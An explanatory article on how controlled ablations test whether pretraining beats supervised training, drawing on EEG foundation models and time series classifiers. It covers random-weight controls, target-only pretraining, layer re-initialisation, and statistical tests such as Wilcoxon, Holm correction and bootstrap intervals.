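# Does pretraining beat supervised training in controlled ablations, and how does the amount of data change the answer?

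## What is being compared when a pretrained model beats a supervised one?

Pretraining means training a neural network on a large, general dataset, usually without task labels, before training it on the task of interest. Supervised training fits a network only to examples of the task that people have labelled. Pretraining underlies modern language models, and researchers have since applied it to images, genomes, muscle signals and brain recordings. The resulting networks are usually called foundation models. *EEG-FM-Compass* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 55 such models for brain recordings, uses the common definition, under which a foundation model learns from broad data and people can then adapt it to many different downstream tasks. A downstream task is whatever someone later wants the model to do, and the downstream data are the labelled examples available for it.

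Papers that introduce a foundation model tend to report that it beats supervised models. Showing that pretraining caused the difference is harder. Researchers test this with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system and measure the change in score. The most detailed ablations of pretraining come from 2026 work on electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp.

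### EEG recordings and the tasks built on them

An EEG recording is a table of numbers, with one row per electrode (or channel) and one column per instant. Technicians usually place the electrodes by an international convention, the 10–20 system. A ten-second segment from TUAB, a large hospital collection, has 23 channels sampled 256 times a second, or 58,880 numbers. A two-second trial from BCI Competition IV 2b, a small laboratory dataset of nine people, has three channels sampled 250 times a second, or 1,500 numbers. Datasets also differ in their people, sites, devices and classes. All this variation is called heterogeneity.

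Labels are scarce, because experts have to supply many of them by hand. Jiang, Zhao and Lu (2024), in *Large Brain Model for Learning Generic Representations with Tremendous EEG Data*, note that a labelled dataset for one task typically comes from a handful of participants and runs to less than tens of hours. Researchers test EEG models on several kinds of task, including:

- Sleep staging: assign each stretch of a recording to one of five sleep stages.
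- Clinical abnormality detection: decide whether a patient's recording is normal or abnormal.
- Motor imagery: tell which movement a person is imagining, for example of the left or the right hand.
- Event-related potentials (ERPs): detect the brief response that follows an event, for example to tell whether a flash on a screen was the one the person was waiting for.

Emotion recognition is another common test, and some studies also include steady-state visual evoked potentials (SSVEP), where the task is to identify which of several flickering targets a person is looking at.

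### From labels to pretrained weights

A supervised baseline is a neural network that learns only from the labelled downstream data. Its weights, or parameters, are adjustable numbers that start out random. In supervised training, the network turns a labelled example into a probability for each class, a loss function scores how far those probabilities are from the correct label, and an optimiser shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss. This repeats many times over the whole training set. The usual EEG example is EEGNet, a compact network that slides learned filters along time and across electrodes. *EEG-FM-Audit* (Wang, Yang and Coyle, 2026) trained versions of EEGNet with roughly 1,600 to 9,400 parameters. On the nine-person dataset, the study trained on eight people, tested on the ninth, and rotated until everyone had served as the test person. This is a cross-subject split, which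 means nobody in the test set appears in training.

Self-supervised pretraining needs no labels because it makes its targets out of the data. The commonest form is masked reconstruction. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, hid about 75% of the patches of each photograph and trained a network to restore the missing pixels. The EEG version, as Liu and colleagues lay it out, cuts the recording X into short patches and hides some of them. An encoder turns what is left into internal features, and a decoder uses those features to produce a full reconstruction X̂. The loss is the squared difference between the two:

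L = ‖X̂ − X‖²

The hope is that, to restore a missing second of signal, the encoder must capture brain rhythms and the relations between neighbouring electrodes, which downstream tasks might also need. Liu and colleagues themselves worry that, because scalp EEG is noisy, a big enough network may use much of its capacity to reproduce the noise.

When Jiang and colleagues built LaBraM, one of the first large EEG models, training on raw waveforms failed to converge. They first trained a separate network to assign each one-second patch a code from a fixed vocabulary, chosen to preserve the patch's frequency content. They then hid patches and trained LaBraM to predict the missing codes. They pretrained on about 2,500 hours of data from around 20 datasets.

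Fine-tuning adapts the pretrained network to a task. To fine-tune LaBraM for abnormality detection, one replaces the layer that predicted codes with a small new classifier (the head), which has outputs for normal and abnormal, and continues training on labelled TUAB segments. In full fine-tuning, every weight in the network can change, so the labels affect the encoder as well as the head.

Frozen evaluation keeps the encoder's weights fixed and trains only a small classifier on its outputs. If that classifier is a single linear layer, the test is called a linear probe. Maye-Lasserre, Nguyen and Simidjievski (2026), in *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models*, used a slightly richer head that also learns how much weight to give each patch. For REVE, an encoder with about 69 million parameters, the head had 2,564 trainable parameters on a four-class motor-imagery task. They froze the encoders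 because, once the labels have updated an encoder, nobody can say which of its useful features came from pretraining. Full fine-tuning instead measures how good a starting point pretraining provides. The choice of protocol can change the ranking of models. In *LaBraM at Scale* (2026), 80 of 325 pairs of pretrained encoders ranked in the opposite order under full fine-tuning than under frozen evaluation.

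### Balanced accuracy and Cohen's kappa

Plain accuracy misleads when one class is common. Suppose a test set has 80 normal and 20 abnormal recordings. A program that always outputs "normal" is 80% accurate but never detects an abnormal recording. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recall for each class, where recall is the share of a class's examples that the model gets right. This program's recall is 100% on normal recordings and 0% on abnormal ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, which is chance for two classes. With four classes, chance is 25%.

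Cohen's kappa (κ) compares the model's labels with the true ones and corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, which for a classifier is its accuracy, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* defines pₑ as the sum, over all classes, of the share of examples that truly belong to the class multiplied by the share that the model assigns to it.

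A model that gets 76 of the 80 normal recordings and 10 of the 20 abnormal ones right has an accuracy of 86% and a balanced accuracy of 72.5%, the average of 95% and 50%. It labels 86 recordings normal (the 76, plus 10 abnormal ones it missed) and 14 abnormal, so the agreement expected by chance is pₑ = 0.80 × 0.86 + 0.20 × 0.14 = 0.716. Then κ = (0.86 − 0.716) / (1 − 0.716), or about 0.51. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, a negative value means worse than chance, and 0 means chance-level agreement, which is what the program that always outputs "normal" gets.

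The score depends on how chance is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* lists several definitions, and under the simplest, where both raters toss a fair coin, the same model would score 0.72. Gains in κ and in balanced accuracy are also on different scales. With two equally common classes, κ equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so a rise of 5 percentage points in balanced accuracy is a rise of 0.10 in κ.

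### What a headline win mixes together

Jiang and colleagues reported that LaBraM outperformed every state-of-the-art method they compared it with. Such claims are typical, and there is no reason to doubt the scores behind this one. But LaBraM differed from the other methods in several ways at once, so we can't tell from the scores which differences caused the improvement.

The pretrained and supervised models differ in both architecture and size. LaBraM is a Transformer, in which every patch can draw information from every other, while many supervised EEG models are small convolutional networks like EEGNet. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the supervised models have between about 700 parameters and 1.1 million, and the foundation models have between 5.8 million and 253 million. It isn't obvious which group the size difference favors, because a larger network can represent more but also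 overfits a small dataset more easily.

The models being compared may also differ in how carefully they were tuned. Every network has settings that a person or a search program must choose, such as the learning rate or the width of the filters, and small networks trained from random weights are sensitive to them. Researchers have more reason to tune their own new model carefully than to tune its competitors. Wang and colleagues complain that earlier comparisons often skipped tuning or did not describe it. On one motor-imagery dataset, they raised EEGNet's performance from chance to well above it just by searching systematically for better settings. Signal preparation can also differ, because each model may come with its own filters and sampling rate.

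The remaining two differences are the ones people usually have in mind when they credit pretraining. The first is outside data, the thousands of hours of recordings that the supervised baseline was not trained on. The second is the pretraining objective, which may be to reconstruct masked parts of the signal, predict the next piece of signal, or give matching features to related segments and different features to unrelated ones. Two foundation models with different objectives generally differ in data and architecture too, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the objective either.

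Maye-Lasserre and colleagues show how badly a ranking can mislead. For any two networks A and B, the gap between their pretrained scores splits exactly into two parts:

pretrained A − pretrained B = (random A − random B) + (gain of A − gain of B)

"Random" is the score of the same architecture with random weights under the same protocol, and "gain" is the pretrained score minus the random score. On one motor-imagery dataset, with frozen encoders, pretrained REVE reached a κ of 0.304 and pretrained EEG-DINO, another foundation model, reached 0.125. With random weights they scored 0.256 and 0.077, so their gains were nearly identical, at 0.047 and 0.048. Pretraining therefore doesn't explain why REVE scored higher, although a leaderboard showing only the pretrained scores would suggest that it does. Architecture alone may not explain the difference either, because the random score also depends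 on how each model receives its input and how well its outputs suit the classifier.

### Three questions that one score cannot answer

A test of whether a pretrained model beats the best alternative should compare it with the strongest model, of any architecture, that can be trained on the labelled data alone and tuned with equal care.

**Are its pretrained weights better than random ones in the same network?** This comparison uses a control with the same architecture but random initial weights. Under full fine-tuning, the control trains on the downstream labels (a from-scratch control). Under frozen evaluation, the control's random weights stay fixed and only the small classifier on top learns (a frozen random control). The pretraining gain is the pretrained model's score minus the matching control's score. Untrained encoders often score fairly well, and *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation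 Models* (2026) argues for reporting an untrained encoder's score beside every frozen score.

**Is outside data better than the task's own data?** Target-only pretraining, also called self-pretraining, uses only the downstream training recordings for the self-supervised stage. If this does as well as pretraining on thousands of hours of recordings from elsewhere, the self-supervised stage may be useful, but the outside recordings are not the reason.

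Two small comparisons from late 2026 show how the answers can differ. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models for Decoding Alzheimer's Disease-Relevant Neural Dynamics* (2026) fine-tuned REVE on recordings from the Sternberg task, a memory test. *Matched-Input Estimates Differ in Sign Across Architectures* (2026) fine-tuned CBraMod, another EEG foundation model, on four-class motor imagery, and gave the supervised network ATCNet the same broadband signal that the foundation models receive.

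| Study | Pretrained, then fully fine-tuned | Same network from random weights | Supervised baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models for Decoding Alzheimer's Disease-Relevant Neural Dynamics* (balanced accuracy, %) | REVE: 65.8 | 57.3 | EEGNet: 63.5 |
| *Matched-Input Estimates Differ in Sign Across Architectures* (accuracy, %; chance is 25) | CBraMod: 48.0 | 34.1 | ATCNet: 65.6 |

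Pretraining helped both networks, REVE by 8.5 points and CBraMod by about 14. REVE ended up 2.3 points ahead of EEGNet because pretraining more than made up for an architecture that learned poorly from the labels alone. CBraMod's larger gain still left it almost 18 points behind ATCNet, so pretraining can improve a network even when a supervised model remains the better choice. Each comparison covers a single task, and the motor-imagery dataset has only nine people, so the results illustrate the logic but don't settle much about EEG. They also can't separate the effect of self-supervised training from that of the outside recordings, because the randomly initialized versions had neither.

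Which question matters depends on who is asking. A hospital choosing a sleep-staging tool needs the best score on new patients at a cost it can afford, and it has no reason to care what produced that score. Large models are at a disadvantage on cost because the hospital has to run the tool every day. Even LaBraM's smallest version, at 5.8 million parameters, is about 600 times the size of the largest EEGNet that Wang and colleagues used.

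Developers need a lot of computing up front to pretrain these models. Liu and colleagues list 120 hours on four graphics processors for CBraMod, and 144 hours on 224 processors for Brain-OF, which also takes in other kinds of brain measurement. *LaBraM at Scale* goes up to 1.97 billion parameters, and its largest collection holds 79,910 hours of EEG. That much computing is worthwhile only if the pretrained weights beat random ones by a useful margin, and assembling the recordings is worthwhile only if outside data beat what the task already provides.

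The most ambitious claim is that these models learn general representations, meaning features of brain activity that serve many tasks with little further training. Jiang and colleagues use the phrase "generic representations" in their title. Repeated wins after full fine-tuning are weak evidence for this claim, because fine-tuning may have rebuilt the encoder for each task. Much stronger evidence would be a single frozen encoder that clearly beats an identical frozen encoder with random weights on sleep, clinical, motor-imagery and ERP tasks.

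## How is each part of a pretrained model's training removed?

Earlier EEG ablations mostly removed single layers. Wang and colleagues instead remove whole learning stages, which they call paradigm-level ablation. The result is reliable only to the extent that the original network and its control match in everything else, and a close match is hard to arrange.

### Random weights in the same architecture

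The most direct control is the same network with random weights. Write P for the pretrained weights and R for the random ones. Let frozen(W) be the test score under frozen evaluation of an encoder with weights W, and let tuned(W) be the score after full fine-tuning from W. Then:

frozen gain = frozen(P) − frozen(R)

fine-tuned gain = tuned(P) − tuned(R)

The frozen gain is measured with the architecture, signal preparation, labelled examples and type of classifier held fixed, so the difference comes from the encoder weights.

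Outside EEG, Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim (2026), in *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*, compared seven published models for general time series with copies that had random weights. They made five copies of each model, each with a different random seed. They extracted features from the pretrained and random versions in the same way and chose the classifiers' settings by the same procedure. Averaged over about 26 public datasets per model and four kinds of classifier, accuracy was 68.9% with pretrained weights and 66.4% with random ones.

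An untrained network gets that close because random filters still respond more strongly to some signal shapes than to others, and a classifier can often find a useful combination among hundreds of them. ROCKET, an established method for classifying time series, is designed to use this effect and never trains its filters. On the 24 datasets that every method in the study could handle, ROCKET averaged 75.4%, while the best of the seven pretrained models averaged 73.1%.

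The control for the fine-tuned gain is a network trained from scratch. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*, built one for each of ten EEG foundation models, with the same type of head and the same labelled training recordings as its pretrained counterpart. They averaged each network's scores over the tasks and subtracted the control's average from the pretrained model's. They also recorded the gain after the first pass through the training data, because pretraining might only save training time. Eight of the ten models were ahead of their controls after one pass and all ten were ahead at the end, so pretraining did more than speed up early training.

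### Quality of the representation and value as a starting point

The frozen gain shows how much more a small classifier can read from the pretrained features than from random ones, and the fine-tuned gain shows how much the pretrained starting point is worth. Subtracting one formula from the other shows when the two agree:

fine-tuned gain − frozen gain = [tuned(P) − frozen(P)] − [tuned(R) − frozen(R)]

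Each bracket is how much a network improves when its encoder is trained on the labels. The two gains are equal only if the pretrained and the random network improve by the same amount.

Maye-Lasserre and colleagues checked this for REVE on five datasets, one each for motor imagery, ERPs, SSVEP, sleep staging and clinical abnormality. With all the labels, fine-tuning raised the pretrained network by 0.051 κ and the randomly initialized one by 0.061 κ, so the average gain from pretraining fell only slightly, from 0.176 to 0.165. But the gain rose from 0.053 to 0.120 on motor imagery and fell from 0.231 to 0.166 on sleep staging.

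Fine-tuning can reduce pretraining's advantage, because with enough labels the random network can learn some of what the other network got from pretraining. Less obviously, it can also increase the advantage, because weights can be useful for training even when a classifier can learn little from their outputs. Tamkin, Singh and colleagues found this in BERT, a language model with twelve layers, in *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (2020). A linear probe on any of the first six layers scored near chance on three language tasks. But when they kept those six layers, put random weights in the later ones and fine-tuned the whole network, accuracy was far higher than with random weights everywhere.

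The gain also depends on the head. With a head that weights the patches, REVE's frozen gain was 0.176, larger than its fine-tuned gain. With a head that averages the patches, the fine-tuned gain was larger, at 0.200 against 0.122 for the frozen model. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim found a similar dependence among frozen time series models. The gain for the largest version of MOMENT was 2.59 points with linear classifiers and 0.93 with nonlinear ones, while the gain for Mantis was 1.15 with linear classifiers and 3.97 with nonlinear ones.

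The training procedure can also reduce the benefit of pretraining. With only 32 labelled examples per class, Maye-Lasserre and colleagues found that REVE's average gain was 0.209 with a frozen encoder and 0.128 after fine-tuning. On SSVEP alone, it dropped from 0.336 to 0.077. The average gain returned to 0.212 when they trained the head first, with the encoder frozen, and then unfroze the encoder. A new head starts random, so its early errors probably push the encoder's weights in unhelpful directions, and the network has little chance to recover on a small dataset.

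Fine-tuning on one task can erase much of pretraining's benefit for other tasks, and the score on the fine-tuned task doesn't show this. In a small test with one random seed, REVE was fine-tuned on SSVEP, frozen again, and tried on sleep staging and clinical abnormality. Two learning rates gave almost the same SSVEP score (0.890 and 0.883), but the network tuned at the lower rate kept 87% of its original pretraining gain on the other two tasks, while the one tuned at the higher rate kept 26%. Frozen scores are therefore more useful for choosing one encoder for many tasks, while fine-tuned scores are enough for choosing the best classifier for a single task.

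### Removing the outside data

Target-only pretraining keeps the self-supervised stage and removes just the outside recordings. Wang and colleagues run it with each foundation model's usual objective, then attach a classifier and fine-tune on the labels. If T stands for the weights that target-only pretraining produces, then:

value of the outside data = tuned(P) − tuned(T)

value of self-supervised training on the task's own data = tuned(T) − tuned(R)

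The two values add up to the fine-tuned gain. P and T use the same architecture, objective and labels but different sources of unlabelled recordings. Outside collections are larger and more varied than one task's data, so the difference between P and T reflects both the amount and the variety of data. Separating these effects would take a third run on outside recordings cut down to the size of the target dataset. In models like LaBraM, the separate network that assigns the codes must also train on the target data alone, or the outside recordings will still influence the model through the codes.

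In an invented example, a pretrained network reaches a balanced accuracy of 74% on a task after full fine-tuning. The same network reaches 66% when trained from scratch and 71% with target-only pretraining. A small, carefully tuned supervised network reaches 73%.

| Comparison (invented numbers) | Points | What the difference is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 74 − 66 | 8 | the pretrained weights |
| 71 − 66 | 5 | self-supervised training on the task's own data |
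| 74 − 71 | 3 | the outside data |
| 74 − 73 | 1 | the advantage over the best alternative |

A paper could truthfully report that pretraining adds 8 points or that the foundation model beats the small network by 1. The 8-point gain is so large partly because the large network does poorly without pretraining, scoring 7 points below the small one when both train only on the labeled data. The outside data add only 3 of the 8 points, but without them the large network would score 2 points below the small one.

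### Removing a borrowed language model

Some EEG models include an existing language model trained on text, in the hope that what it learned about the structure of sentences will also help with sequences of brain activity. To test this, Wang and colleagues replace the language model with three Transformer attention layers that start from random weights, then repeat the pretraining on the large EEG collection before fine-tuning. The rest of the model, the recordings and the objective stay the same.

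Replacing the language model with three new layers removes its knowledge of text and also changes the architecture, so either could explain a drop in the score. Keeping the full language model but randomizing its weights would be a stricter control. NeuroLM, one of the tested models, classifies a recording by writing a word such as "Yes" or "No", and without its language model it wrote nothing. That shows that the answer format needs a network that can write, but it doesn't show whether knowledge of text helps to decode EEG.

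In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) removed the language model from three popular forecasting methods built around one, or replaced it with a basic attention layer. The forecasts got no worse, and in most cases they improved. This result is easier to interpret than a drop in accuracy would be, because it shows that those forecasts didn't depend on the language model's knowledge of text.

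### Finding out what the pretrained weights contain

A large gain from pretraining doesn't say what the network learned. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues use three further designs to find out.

They begin with features that EEG researchers have computed by hand for years, such as the strength of each frequency at each electrode and the way signals vary together across electrodes. If H stands for these classical features, they give H to the classifier in both arms:

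gain beyond classical features = frozen(P + H) − frozen(R + H)

This gain is measured with the same encoders, labels and classifier as the frozen gain, but with the classical features H added. If the frozen gain is large and this gain is close to zero, the pretrained features overlap heavily with what a researcher could have computed without any pretraining. There are far more classical features than encoder outputs, so H is compressed until it is no wider than the encoder's output.

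A small gain over random features can be misleading, because useless random features may confuse the classifier and lower the baseline's score. A second comparison therefore subtracts the score of H alone from frozen(P + H). With 32 labelled examples per class, the gain over random features was 0.010 κ, but the gain over H alone was only 0.004, with an uncertainty interval that included zero.

The next design adds labels to the pretraining itself. Two copies of a network start from identical random weights and train on the same recordings, in both cases taken from the downstream task. One copy only reconstructs hidden patches. The other minimises a combined loss:

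L = L(reconstruction) + 0.02 × L(label)

Here L(label) is the error of a simple classifier that predicts the task's labels from the encoder's output. If the copy trained with labels learns features that work on new people and the other copy doesn't, then neither the architecture nor the recordings were the obstacle, which suggests the problem is the reconstruction objective. They then duplicate the copy trained with labels, including its optimiser state, and continue training with and without the label term. Comparing the two runs shows whether reconstruction alone preserves the features learned from the labels.

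The last design removes certain properties from the recordings used for pretraining, then tests the frozen encoder on normal EEG. One transformation shifts the phase of each frequency by a random amount, which is the same for all electrodes. This keeps the strength of every rhythm and the relations between electrodes but scrambles the shape and timing of the waves. If an encoder pretrained on these signals does as well as one pretrained on real EEG, the preserved properties are enough to produce the benefit of pretraining. To check whether the task itself needs the scrambled properties, a small supervised network is also trained on transformed versions of the task's recordings. If its score collapses, the labels depend on the scrambled properties even though pretraining didn't need them.

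### Resetting some layers and keeping others

All these designs treat the encoder as a single block. Partial re-initialisation instead puts random weights into some layers of a pretrained network and then fine-tunes everything. Tamkin and colleagues introduced it for BERT as an alternative to deleting layers, because deletion makes the network smaller and a smaller network might do worse for that reason alone. Re-initialisation keeps the size and architecture constant and changes only the starting values. BERT's layers also have bypass connections, so the network can learn to ignore a random layer that hurts its performance.

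In one experiment, they kept the first k pretrained layers, reset the rest, and measured the fine-tuned score for each k from 0 to 12. In the other, they took blocks of three neighbouring layers and reset either that block or everything else. A block was necessary for the full score if resetting it lowered the score, and sufficient for some of the gain if keeping it alone beat a random network. On a task about whether a passage answers a question, almost all the benefit of pretraining came from the first four layers. On sentiment, resetting the middle layers was especially damaging.

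Fadlon and Bar (2026), in *How Much Pretraining Does Structured Data Need?*, applied the method to two language models of about a billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on ordinary text tasks and on tables, such as patient records or bank customers, rewritten as sentences. On text, accuracy kept improving as they preserved more pretrained layers. On tables, the benefit levelled off after the first layer or two, and a model cut down to a single layer did about as well as the full model. Measuring only the overall gain from pretraining would not have shown this difference, or that most of the network was unnecessary for tables.

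A variant resets layers after fine-tuning instead of before. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) returns one layer at a time to its state before fine-tuning, leaves the others unchanged and measures the drop in test performance without further training. The drop shows how much the final network depends on the changes fine-tuning made to that layer. A large drop means the layer's starting weights were not good enough for the task. In the convolutional networks studied, the final layers were among the most sensitive.

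### How an ablation misleads

Any of these designs can produce a wrong number if the control differs from the original in more than it should.

Removing pretraining often changes the head or the architecture too. When Wang and colleagues remove pretraining altogether, they extract the core encoder and attach a standard classifier. For NeuroLM, this replaces a model that writes its answer with one that picks a class, so the difference reflects the answer format as well as the weights. Some controls also keep part of the pretrained model. Fadlon and Bar's "random" networks and the BERT networks of Tamkin and colleagues keep the pretrained embedding layer, which turns words into numbers, so the gains measured against them leave out whatever the embeddings contribute. Fadlon and Bar did this deliberately, but a reader who assumed their control was trained entirely from scratch would underestimate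 the benefit of pretraining.

Using the same training settings for both arms can bias a comparison in a way that is harder to spot. A pretrained network usually needs a low learning rate, because a high one destroys what it has already learned, while a randomly initialized network often needs a higher one to learn well. Tamkin and colleagues trained all their variants at a learning rate of 0.00002, which is typical for fine-tuning pretrained BERT but may be too low for a version with many random layers. If so, they somewhat overestimate the gains from pretraining. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues avoid this problem by testing the same four learning rates for both arms and selecting the best one for each on validation data.

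Fadlon and Bar fine-tuned the fully pretrained models both in the ordinary way and with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them, and reported the better result. They fine-tuned the random networks only in the ordinary way. This favours pretraining, so it can't explain why they found so little benefit on tables, though it may have widened the gap on text.

Training time can also distort the comparison. In the REVE experiments, the pretrained network came within 90% of its best validation score after 1 to 2.3 passes through the data on SSVEP, sleep and clinical tasks, while the randomly initialized network took 5 to 9. If training had stopped after three passes, the random network's slower start would have looked like a worse final result. Target-only pretraining has no obvious fair training budget. Matching the number of passes gives the network trained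 on the small dataset far fewer updates, but matching the number of updates means it sees the same recordings many times. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues matched updates in the label-loss experiment, so with about 24,000 recording segments per dataset, the network saw each segment roughly 500 times.

Even a perfectly matched control can mislead if the parts interact. Suppose the invented network from earlier, which scores 74%, also contains a borrowed language model. Removing the outside data still lowers the score to 71%, and removing the language model instead lowers it to 72%. These separate losses add up to 5 points, but if removing both parts lowers the score to 62%, the combined loss is 12 points, because each part partly compensates when the other is removed. The outside data then add 3 points when the language model is present and 10 when it isn't, and both figures are equally correct.

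Parts can also depend on each other. Tamkin and colleagues kept every pretrained layer of BERT but shuffled their order before fine-tuning. On average, the shuffled networks did little better than a randomly initialized one, so most of the benefit came from how the layers work together, not from any single layer. Measuring an interaction requires training every combination, which means four networks for two parts and eight for three. When each network needs days of pretraining, few groups have the compute to do this, and most published ablations remove one part at a time.

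## When is a comparison fair, and when is a difference real?

Even with a matched control, the gap between two scores can mislead in two ways. It may be an accident of the datasets the researchers used, or it may be real but come from something other than pretraining, such as more careful tuning of one network or test data that the pretrained model has already seen. The time series study by Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim is a good case for examining both problems because it reports every model's score on every dataset, and its average gain of 2.58 percentage points is small enough for each problem to matter.

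### Seven models and 183 pairs

They took seven released models from four families: three sizes of MOMENT, two versions of Mantis, and one model each from UniTS and NuTime. They tested them on data from the UEA archive, a public collection of 30 classification datasets in which each example has several channels. The tasks range from spoken Arabic digits to heartbeats.

All the encoders stayed frozen. Four classifiers took their features as input: two linear ones (ridge and logistic regression) and two that can learn curved boundaries between classes (a support vector machine and a random forest). Each pair compares one model's pretrained score on one dataset, averaged over the four classifiers, with its score from random weights, averaged over the four classifiers and five random seeds. Some combinations needed too much compute or failed to run, which left 26 datasets for six of the models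 and 27 for UniTS, or 183 pairs in total. The pretrained weights scored higher in 127 pairs, tied in 3 and scored lower in 53.

| Model | Mean gain (points) | 95% interval | Wins / ties / losses | p | p after Holm correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuTime | 5.19 | 2.80 to 7.85 | 21 / 0 / 5 | below 0.001 | 0.002 |
| MOMENT-Small | 2.29 | −1.20 to 5.46 | 21 / 1 / 4 | 0.011 | 0.066 |
| UniTS | 2.24 | 0.80 to 3.83 | 18 / 1 / 8 | 0.021 | 0.107 |
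| Mantis | 2.56 | −0.29 to 5.45 | 18 / 1 / 7 | 0.053 | 0.210 |
| MOMENT-Large | 1.76 | −1.73 to 4.82 | 16 / 0 / 10 | 0.075 | 0.225 |
| MantisV2 | 2.58 | 0.16 to 5.08 | 16 / 0 / 10 | 0.116 | 0.233 |
| MOMENT-Base | 1.43 | −2.02 to 4.67 | 17 / 0 / 9 | 0.143 | 0.233 |

### Why a matched control needs a strong rival beside it

NuTime gained the most from pretraining, but it is a weak classifier. On the 24 datasets that every method could handle, pretrained NuTime averaged 65.3%, while Mantis with random weights averaged 69.8%. Gain over a matched control is therefore a poor basis for choosing between models.

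Comparing pretrained models only with rival methods leads to the opposite mistake, undervaluing pretraining. Pretraining added about 2.6 points to Mantis, but every pretrained model still scored below three specialised methods on the same 24 datasets. ROCKET averaged 75.4%, and Hydra and Quant averaged 75.2%.

The comparison with ROCKET isn't perfectly fair, because the foundation models' scores are averages over four classifiers, while ROCKET uses one that suits it. This explains only part of the gap, because Mantis trailed ROCKET by 2.3 points on the shared datasets and would still have trailed by about 1.5 points with logistic regression alone. The specialised methods also ran with default settings, which if anything lowered their scores. Mantis does look better when the datasets are compared one by one, with the top score on six of the 24 and a better average rank than Quant.

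### What ROCKET does with random filters

ROCKET draws 10,000 short filters, called kernels, at random. Each has a random length of 7, 9 or 11 values, random weights w, a random offset b and a random spacing d between the points it reads. Sliding a kernel along a series T gives an output at each position i:

output(i) = b + w₁T(i) + w₂T(i + d) + w₃T(i + 2d) + …

ROCKET keeps two numbers per kernel, the largest output and the share of positions where the output is above zero. A series of any length becomes 20,000 numbers, and a linear classifier learns from the labels how to weight them. *MINIROCKET* (2020), a faster successor, attributes most of the accuracy to the random spacing and the share of positive outputs.

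*ROCKET* (2019), which introduced the method, explains that a single random kernel matches a useful pattern only roughly, so the method relies on using a great many of them. *Bake off redux* (2023), a large comparison of time series classifiers, describes the method as equivalent to a one-layer convolutional network with random kernels and a trained output layer. It is therefore a frozen random control that was designed to perform well.

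The drawback is a very large number of features, many of them irrelevant. *Detach-ROCKET* (2023) cites a theoretical result that the error in approximating a target with n fixed functions shrinks no faster than (1/n)^(2/d), where d is here the length of the series. For a series of 512 points, doubling the number of kernels lowers this bound by only about 0.3%. The bound applies to a very broad class of targets, and since 10,000 kernels work well in practice, the boundaries between classes in real datasets are presumably much simpler.

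Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim suggest that the surrounding pipeline, as well as random features, helps untrained foundation models score well. Most of these models encode each channel separately and then combine the results, and this step is the same whether or not the weights are trained.

### The paired test

Random Mantis scored 99.3% on one dataset, BasicMotions, and 22.9% on another, Handwriting. With scores this spread out, comparing the two lists of scores as wholes would hide a gain of 2.6 points. A paired test avoids this by using only the difference within each dataset. The study used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion* (2025) describes the test as ranking the differences by size, ignoring their signs, then restoring the signs and adding up the ranks of the positive differences.

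In Mantis, for example, pretraining won on 18 datasets, lost on 7 and tied on one. Ranking the 25 nonzero differences from 1 (smallest) to 25 (largest) gives ranks that add up to 325. If pretraining made no difference, wins and losses would be equally likely at every rank, and the ranks of the wins would add up to about half the total, or 162.5. They add up to about 233. The seven losses make up the other 92, a large share for so few, because four of them were by 9 to 12 points and so rank high. If pretraining made no difference, a split at least this lopsided would occur about 5.3% of the time, so p = 0.053, just above the conventional limit of 5%.

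*MARS* (2026), a paper on comparing classifiers, criticizes ranks for hiding the difference between a marginal win and a substantial one. The criticism has some merit here, since Mantis's two largest gains, 17.9 and 14.0 points, are only one rank apart.

### Correcting for seven tests

Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real effect. With seven independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. Holm's correction keeps the overall chance at or below 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/7, the next smallest with 0.05/6 and so on, and stops at the first failure. NuTime passes easily. MOMENT-Small is next, but its p-value of 0.011 is above 0.05/6 (about 0.0083), so it fails, and so do the other five models. The corrected values in the table apply the same rule by multiplying the p-value instead of dividing the threshold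 (0.011 × 6 = 0.066).

All seven average gains are positive, and a test that pools all 183 pairs gives p below 0.001. But the pairs come from only 28 datasets, so a dataset that happens to suit pretraining can count up to seven times. The usual procedure, which *Time for a change* (2016) describes for repeated runs, is to average within each dataset first so that it counts once. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim average over seeds and classifiers, but their pooled test, which they treat as secondary, doesn't average over models. A small average benefit from pretraining looks likely, but it is much less clear which models other than NuTime benefit.

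### The bootstrap interval

The study uses a bootstrap to estimate the size of the effect, which a p-value doesn't give. The bootstrap treats the 26 differences as a stand-in for those on all the datasets one might have tested. A program draws 26 of them at random with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all, and averages them. It repeats this 10,000 times and discards the lowest and highest 2.5% of the averages. For MOMENT-Base, the remaining averages range from −2.02 to 4.67 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a modest harm to a gain three times the measured one.

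The interval and the rank test sometimes disagree. MOMENT-Small won on 21 of 26 datasets and has an uncorrected p of 0.011, but its interval includes zero, largely because it lost 21.8 points on HandMovementDirection and 19.3 on AtrialFibrillation. The AtrialFibrillation loss amounts to about three of its 15 test recordings. MantisV2's interval just excludes zero, but its p-value is 0.116 and its median gain is only 0.8 points, so a minority of datasets with large gains pull up the average.

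### A non-significant difference is not equality

The corrected test found no significant effect of pretraining for six of the seven models, but Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim warn against concluding that pretraining did nothing for them. A test can miss a real effect when there is too little data. The same mistake is common elsewhere. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

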